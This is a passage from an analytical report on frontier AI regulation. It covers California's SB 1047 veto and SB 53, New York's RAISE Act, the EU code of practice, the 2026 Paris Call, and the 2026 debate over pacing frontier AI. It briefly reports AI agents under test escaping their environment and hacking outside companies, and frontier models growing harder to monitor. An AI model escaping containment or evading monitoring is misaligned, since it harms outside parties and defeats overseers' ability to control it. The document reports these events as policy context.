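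### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

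But Newsom rejected some of the industry's arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also disagreed with the view, central to OpenAI's case, that the state had no role in national security risks from AI.

Casado of Andreessen Horowitz later told Brice that a venture capitalist is biased and should not lead such a debate, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". His remark is good evidence that investors were prominent in the debate, but it doesn't establish that they changed Newsom's mind.

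### Regulating uses or models

One of the most common objections was that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Midha (2024), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, raised this objection to the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, and Howard had made a similar argument about the venture capital pledge. Ramaswamy also argued that a law aimed at developers would add little benefit because federal law already prohibits making biological weapons or launching large cyberattacks.

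The argument works well for hiring, lending and medicine. The same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another, and the hospital or employer using it is an identifiable organization a regulator can inspect. The argument works much less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Someone planning a biological attack will not comply with rules on proper use, and the criminal law may reach that person only after people have died. The developer is often the only law-abiding party who could prevent the misuse. Anthropic compared models to laptops to make this point. A manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

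Newsom's version of the objection was that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This overstates the burden, because the developer would have tested and audited the model as a whole, not each function separately. His point about small but dangerous models is stronger, but it is an argument for a law that covers more developers, and the investors who welcomed his veto wanted the opposite.

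### Open-weight models

Lofgren's letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) made the open-source case most directly. She argued that if the original developer is liable when somebody else misuses its model, "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". Start-ups would suffer most, because many build on free models they could not afford to train. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's general aims but asked for changes to protect open-source developers.

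Lofgren also feared that entrepreneurs would not build on a model that its developer could turn off with a "kill switch". Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the final text confirms this. A start-up that rents access to a closed model already risks having the developer withdraw that access.

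The liability argument is harder to dismiss. The bill required developers to assess what might happen if someone modified a model, including by removing its safeguards. The original developer was responsible for modified copies unless another company spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to fine-tune the model, which made that company the developer of a new model. Publishing a model's weights would probably have been lawful if the model could not help with a weapon even without safeguards. Otherwise, the developer would have struggled to show that publishing them was reasonable.

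The bill would probably have blocked some open releases, but mainly the ones it was meant to block. Nobody knows how many harmless releases it would also have discouraged. Because tests can't rule out every danger, cautious lawyers might have advised against publishing a model that was actually safe. Lofgren pointed out that in July 2024 a federal telecommunications agency had recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them for the time being.

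Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese open-weight models took the lead anyway.

### Whether the evidence came too early

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but that discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. Sherman of Meta said there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill required. After the veto, Casado argued that lawmakers should wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

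Wiener replied by citing OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. On testing standards, the bill's sponsors noted in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published guidance in July 2024 and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The guidance was still a draft, but the final bill required developers only to consider such documents.

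Lofgren was right that nobody had observed a catastrophe, but the bill was meant to prevent one, so its supporters could offer only evidence of growing capabilities. If the tests were too immature for a law, as Sherman objected, there was also little reason to trust the promise Meta had made in Seoul a month earlier to assess its models for severe risks.

After the veto, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave the most developed reply to the demand for more evidence. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. The paper argues that poor evidence can justify delaying a ban, which might target the wrong thing, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because mandatory risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. Companies have little incentive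 to produce it on their own, since a written record of a danger can help a plaintiff in court.

The argument is convincing for process rules, which made up much of SB 1047. It gives less support to the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Casper and colleagues also defend cost and computing thresholds for process rules. They admit that these thresholds measure danger poorly, but a mistake would mean only that some company did unnecessary paperwork.

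They also compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that a prominent proposal for such a policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The comparison shows that people can use a demand for evidence to stall, but it can't show that Lofgren or Newsom was stalling.

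Their answer to the fear of a slippery slope is more useful because it also applies to Torenberg's description of the venture capital pledge as a Trojan horse. They write that process rules may well lead to stricter ones, but that this would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers. A company that objects to that possibility is therefore objecting to what the public might learn.

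### What survived in SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. One of its leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill and was among the five authors with undisclosed affiliations. In its final report, in June 2025, the group favored more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Anthropic summed up the approach with the group's own phrase, "trust but verify".

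Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its heaviest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, according to National Law Review. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, a requirement with no direct equivalent in SB 1047.

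The new law does not ban risky releases or require audits or a shutdown capability. It also drops the identity checks on computing customers and the link between a developer's safety plan and its liability for a disaster. It keeps the whistleblower protections and incident reporting, but the reporting deadline is now 15 days, as Anthropic had requested in 2024, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

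Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was ten times as high even for the cheapest model it covered. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it.

Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, so the law does make some safety promises enforceable. But the company still writes those promises, and a strict, detailed framework carries more legal risk than a vague one, which might encourage vagueness. Anthropic had anticipated this in August 2024, when it warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" with little to fear except public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such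 as liability. A year later it endorsed SB 53 without them, praising the bill for using disclosure instead of technical mandates.

Removing most of the provisions that critics had attacked in 2024 reduced opposition to the bill but did not end it. OpenAI again preferred a federal approach. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have let a voluntary commitment satisfy a state law. Meta also lobbied against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz gave the final law some credit for considering start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

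### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, went through a similar change after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that brought most of it into line with SB 53.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the final amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
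| Risky releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The penalties in New York's original bill matched those SB 1047 would have imposed for a $100 million model, but amendments cut them by 90%. The final version is still somewhat stricter than California's SB 53 because it keeps a shorter reporting deadline and adds a specialized office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

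### Enforcement and cost so far

Opponents had predicted that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California and make them withhold models. Neither prediction can be checked directly because the bill was vetoed. Wiener had a good answer to the first, which was that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving to Texas.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and California's developers have continued to release frontier models. The law is only a weak test of the predictions, because it requires much less than SB 1047 and the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks. The most direct evidence on cost comes from Anthropic, which had applied its own safety policy to two major launches by July 2024 and called the burden reasonable for a company able to train such models. Anthropic gave no figure,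 and because it promotes its safety work, it has some interest in calling the burden reasonable.

There is little official information about enforcement. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and ZwillGen notes that the attorney general's annual reports begin then too. An early dispute over the wording of OpenAI's own framework shows how hard the law may be to apply. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

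## Companies that declined to sign: the EU code of practice and the 2026 Paris Call

California's legislators tried to turn companies' existing promises into law. The European Union passed its law first, the AI Act in 2024, and then appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code describing how companies could comply. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and gave its reasons.

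In November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which, unlike the EU code of practice, is not backed by any law. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

### A voluntary way to meet legal duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, took part in the drafting, which overran a May deadline, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Two of the three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines in terms of the abilities of the most advanced models.

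The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. The chairs who led the drafting said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to update it.

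The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### The safety chapter

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission, has ten commitments, most of which describe one procedure. The company first writes a framework that divides each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The framework sets out the safeguards each tier would require and the company's estimate of when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

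Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing the ability to direct or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The company may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

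Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than another that has already passed the process or was on the market before the code. It can also skip it if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. After release, the company gives outside researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and promises not to retaliate against those who follow its disclosure rules.

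A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The remaining commitments cover protection of model weights, responsibility for risk within the company, and record-keeping.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, which also let companies choose their own thresholds. But under the code, the Commission's AI Office receives each company's unredacted framework, and a detailed report on each model by its release or shortly after. The public might see much less, because signers have to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

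### What a signature is worth

A signer can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signers follow the code, and the AI Office will still treat a company as acting in good faith if it needs time to put every measure in place. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signers that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

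A company may legally refuse to sign the code, but it then has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the code. Companies that refuse may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

Nor does signing guarantee that a company is safe from penalties. The code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

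### Meta's refusal and the other responses

Meta announced on July 18, 2025, eight days after the code's publication, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in a statement quoted by Kroet (2025) that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He objected that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also argued that the code would slow AI development in Europe and hold back European companies.

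OpenAI had already said it would sign. In a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company probably would too and praised the AI Office for dealing directly with industry. Google and Anthropic had not yet announced a position. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signers, including all four of these companies, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. Meta is not listed. Some leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing, but this does not show that they refused, since the code has no deadline.

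xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that the safety chapter was not its main difficulty, although that chapter contains the most demanding tests.

Meta's refusal to sign is hard to explain as an objection to safety frameworks in general, since the company had already published one under the Seoul commitments. Signatories to the code must write a similar document, but a regulator can read it in full and ask questions about it.

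### The executives' letter and the Act's timetable

Kaplan said Meta shared the concerns of European businesses that had recently asked for a delay in an open letter. Mistral was among the companies that wanted the EU to postpone the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Catenaa's *Meta Won’t Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) names the chip-equipment maker ASML and the aircraft manufacturer Airbus as signers of the letter, but describes it as a request to delay the code rather than the Act. Delaying only the code would have done little for the signers, because the Act's duties would still have applied and companies would have had less guidance on how to meet them.

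Mistral wanted more time before the Act applied, but it signed the code. A company can dislike a law, fail to stop it, and then choose the easiest way to comply, so signing the code is weak evidence that a company supports the Act.

The Commission rejected the request in July 2025, but the EU later postponed part of the Act through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices.

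| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Enforcement against providers of new general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The executives got 12 to 16 months of the two years, and only for the high-risk rules. Those rules probably mattered more to a manufacturer such as Airbus than the rules for general-purpose models. Frontier developers got no extra time. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing a person without their consent.

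The dates alone do not show that the letter caused the delay. Governments were also behind schedule. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact point for market supervision that they were supposed to set up by August 2025. Because national authorities were not ready to enforce the law, it might have been delayed even without the letter.

### What changed between the drafts

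The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten. The duties are not necessarily weaker, because drafters can merge commitments without removing what they require. The final text includes outside evaluation, incident reports and the duty to hold back an unacceptable model.

A more substantial change had already happened by the third draft, which contained no key performance indicators. The drafters said not to expect any in the final code either. These would have given the AI Office a more definite way to judge whether signers were keeping their commitments. The drafters said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, which gives the regulator more information but leaves more to its judgment.

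Companies may have lobbied for these changes, but the drafting documents do not show that they did. The chairs wrote that they had considered feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not attribute any particular change to a company. Lawyers could have removed the same passages that companies disliked, out of concern that the code might exceed the Act. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need the companies' comments on each draft and some record of why the drafters accepted them.

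### Whether the code goes beyond the law

In his statement, Kaplan did not name the measures he thought went too far, so the claim can only be checked by comparing the code with the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Each of the ten commitments cites this article as part of its legal basis.

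The code is nevertheless more demanding than the Act in its details. It normally requires outside evaluation of a model, which Article 55 does not. Signers must also give the AI Office a general description of how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, which a company could reasonably regard as a commercial secret. Meta therefore had some grounds for its complaint, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration. The two-day deadline for some incidents is a fair interpretation of "without undue delay", and the code mostly spells out duties already in the Act.

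The code can influence companies that don't sign it, although its defenders can correctly say that it imposes no legal obligation on them. If the AI Office expects non-signatories to compare their measures with the code, the code becomes the standard for everyone. Meta could leave out external evaluation, but it would then have to explain why its own tests were good enough. Wildeford's point about negligence applies here too, with a regulator instead of a judge making the comparison.

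Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that rejects the code is left with the Act's much shorter and vaguer text and has to persuade the regulator that its own interpretation is right. The code does create some uncertainty. It often requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so a signer's duties can grow whenever researchers find a better test. A signer also cannot be certain that the Commission will accept its work. Some lawyers might still prefer to rely on the Act alone, since a company has more room to argue about a general duty than about a missed deadline, but that flexibility would make the company's legal position less certain.

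Meta's release of open-weight models may also have influenced its decision not to sign, although Kaplan's quoted remarks do not mention it. Under the code, a signer may have to recall a model, which is impossible once the weights are public. But Mistral also releases open-weight models, and it signed. The code also makes some duties lighter for such models, since a company no longer has to protect the weights from theft once it has published them.

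### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, far above the maximum under California's SB 53.

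The Commission has few staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the code's chairs had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code by now or to have complied with its three chapters in another way.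 This supports the view that the code sets the standard even for companies that refuse to sign it.

It is unclear whether Meta has faced more questions because it refused to sign. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies that received the Commission's requests. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. The news outlet Euractiv asked Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral whether they had received a request, but none had answered by publication.

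The best-documented scrutiny has fallen on two signers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published an account of how its practices matched the code only days before enforcement began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

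By late November, the Commission's only known enforcement actions were still requests for information. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society, the French AI safety group CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The problem applies whether or not a company signed, because a regulator with 36 evaluators must take much of what companies declare on trust.

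So far, refusal has had no publicly known consequence for Meta beyond losing the easier route to compliance. Any further consequences could take years, because enforcement for models that predate August 2025 does not start until 2027, and the Commission has drafted rules giving itself five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

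### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on November 9, 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined the discussions, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has three main parts. Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. They accept that everyone involved in AI has some responsibility for it, and they promise to share information about serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Several of the developers' promises overlap with the EU code but are much looser.

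| | EU code, safety chapter | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Normally required before release | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Risk limits | Each company sets measurable tiers | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | Share "timely information" and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Stopping a model | Do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Be able to shut down models within the developer's control |
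| Legal force | A way to comply with the AI Act, which carries fines | None |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It covers training and a company's internal use of its models, as well as released products. OpenAI signed it after opposing SB 1047, which contained a similar duty. The company has not necessarily changed its position, since its objections to the bill were mostly about state regulation.

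The signers also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized. This promise depends almost entirely on existing law. Companies in the EU already have to obey the AI Act, and in a country with no such standards, the promise requires nothing until the authorities adopt some.

CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, because the Call sets no deadline for the common framework and no shared limit on risk, and nobody has the job of checking whether the signers keep their word. The Call could still be useful if governments follow it with common tests, which would make it harder for companies to choose the evaluations that suit them.

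The first countries to sign the Paris Call were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Seven of them had already signed the more demanding EU code, so the Call probably committed them to little that was new. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), four research and civil society organizations also supported the Call, and the statement remained open to others.

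The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, without explanation. The Dutch and French versions call for urgent results in "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version. Neither government says who asked for it.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and Stanciuc reports no reasons from them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the United States did not boycott the meeting. Google had signed the EU code, which is much more demanding, and had joined the White House accord two months earlier, so its decision not to sign in Paris is weak evidence that it opposes voluntary commitments. Meta had also joined the White House accord. Its objections to the EU code concerned the code's relationship to the AI Act, and those objections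 would not apply to a declaration without legal force.

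## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI and the replies from investors and executives

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for a way to slow down frontier AI, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan with the same aim. Both came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked outside companies. Neither the statement nor the plan committed anyone to train models more slowly, but several investors and executives attacked the idea, as did President Trump.

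### A request to prepare

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down. Their only request was that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions needed to pace AI development.

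They did not ask any company to slow down, and they did not describe the tools. A joint slowdown would require at least some way to check on rivals. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%), with percentages based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also noted that none of the well-known signers came from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The count is a poor measure of how many employees agreed with the letter, because it includes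 only those willing to sign within a day.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. On July 29, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, Altman answered, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and said he preferred "pace" (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*).

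Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the signers had understated the danger. He wanted them to write that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger but thought many people would not have signed a version that included the word "stop".

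### The first objections

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects the early criticism. Steven Sinofsky, a start-up investor and former Microsoft executive, mocked the signers for asking the government to stop their own work. The entrepreneur Suhail Doshi wanted regulators to act only against companies that release unsafe models. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes technology regulation, objected to the two leading companies seeking worldwide limits on the whole sector. He thought a global body would fail to restrain China and leave the United States more vulnerable. Others accused the signers of regulatory capture or virtue signaling, and some people at Google DeepMind made the second accusation.

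Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing for a slowdown and starting one. This is a fair reply to Sinofsky, since nobody had asked the government to stop anything yet, but a weaker one to Thierer, who objected to the international effort itself, which the signers had requested.

Much of the disagreement came from different forecasts. In August, Mowshowitz argued in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the opponents wanted AI to advance quickly by historical standards, and that most signers wanted at least that much. But the signers also expected a sudden acceleration once AI could do AI research by itself. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicted that companies would then make three to six months of progress at least every 24 hours. People who expect this can call a slowdown modest even if AI continues to improve faster than it does today, while people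 who don't expect it see only the slowdown's drawbacks.

The argument continued through August, when the investor Gavin Baker discussed Anthropic on the *All-In* podcast. Amodei answered with a long post defending the company's approach to regulation and its habit of talking about AI's risks (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, a venture investor who co-hosts the podcast and was President Trump's AI adviser until March, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licenses.

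### What Anthropic promised alone

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the July signers, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. The models of 2026 were capable enough to study, and he believed that an extra year or two before they reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. "Pacing does not mean halting model training," he wrote. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm it.

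The first step in Amodei's plan was to embed evaluators at each frontier developer. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic promised to admit them immediately whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require other developers to admit them too.

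In the next step, which needed the rivals' agreement, companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

In the last step, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states, above all China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected a shared system for testing models before release to be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself to be harder still.

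Anthropic's solo promise therefore covered inspection and did not include a slowdown. A company with embedded evaluators can train its next model as fast as before. Still, inspection has to come early in any plan of this kind, since a company that can't see what its rivals are training has little reason to trust them. (Amodei returned to the speed limit and proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, the subject of Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).)

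### Support, with conditions

Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

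Altman later said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" to allow for safety checks and monitoring, and that the slowdown would be worth it. OpenAI also made a sacrifice by putting off its share sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. But Altman, like Amodei, did not name a rate of progress or a date, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right." Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause and started xAI the same year, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he would do. In an interview that summer he had suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, because they have the expertise and an incentive to find faults.

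Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He had his own proposal for a standards body that would test models for national security risks. He thought the industry would probably have to pay for it so that it could afford good engineers and enough computing power. Huamani (2026) reports this and most of the other executives' positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

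Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the call with more reservations. He supported deliberate pacing and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but wrote that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should include other companies, countries and academics. Microsoft sells other companies' models through its cloud business and develops its own, so it would not want two or three suppliers to set the terms. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but criticized Anthropic for treating its models too much like people.

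The supporters had commercial reasons as well as safety ones. A joint slowdown tends to preserve existing positions, which would suit a company in the lead. A company slightly behind might also welcome it if the leader slowed more. Because of these motives, promising to slow down only when everyone else did required fairly little sacrifice, though this does not make the executives insincere.

### The opponents

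By September 13 Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. The simplest way to avoid building superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected what he took to be their conditions, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. He therefore objected to the coordination and the regulation, but not to a company choosing to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Sacks still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He also co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures.

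President Trump opposed any slowdown, saying during a visit to Ireland that it would give China an advantage. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the plan against Trump. Some conservative media were equally hostile. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial also published on September 14, called Amodei probably the most annoying chief executive in the country.

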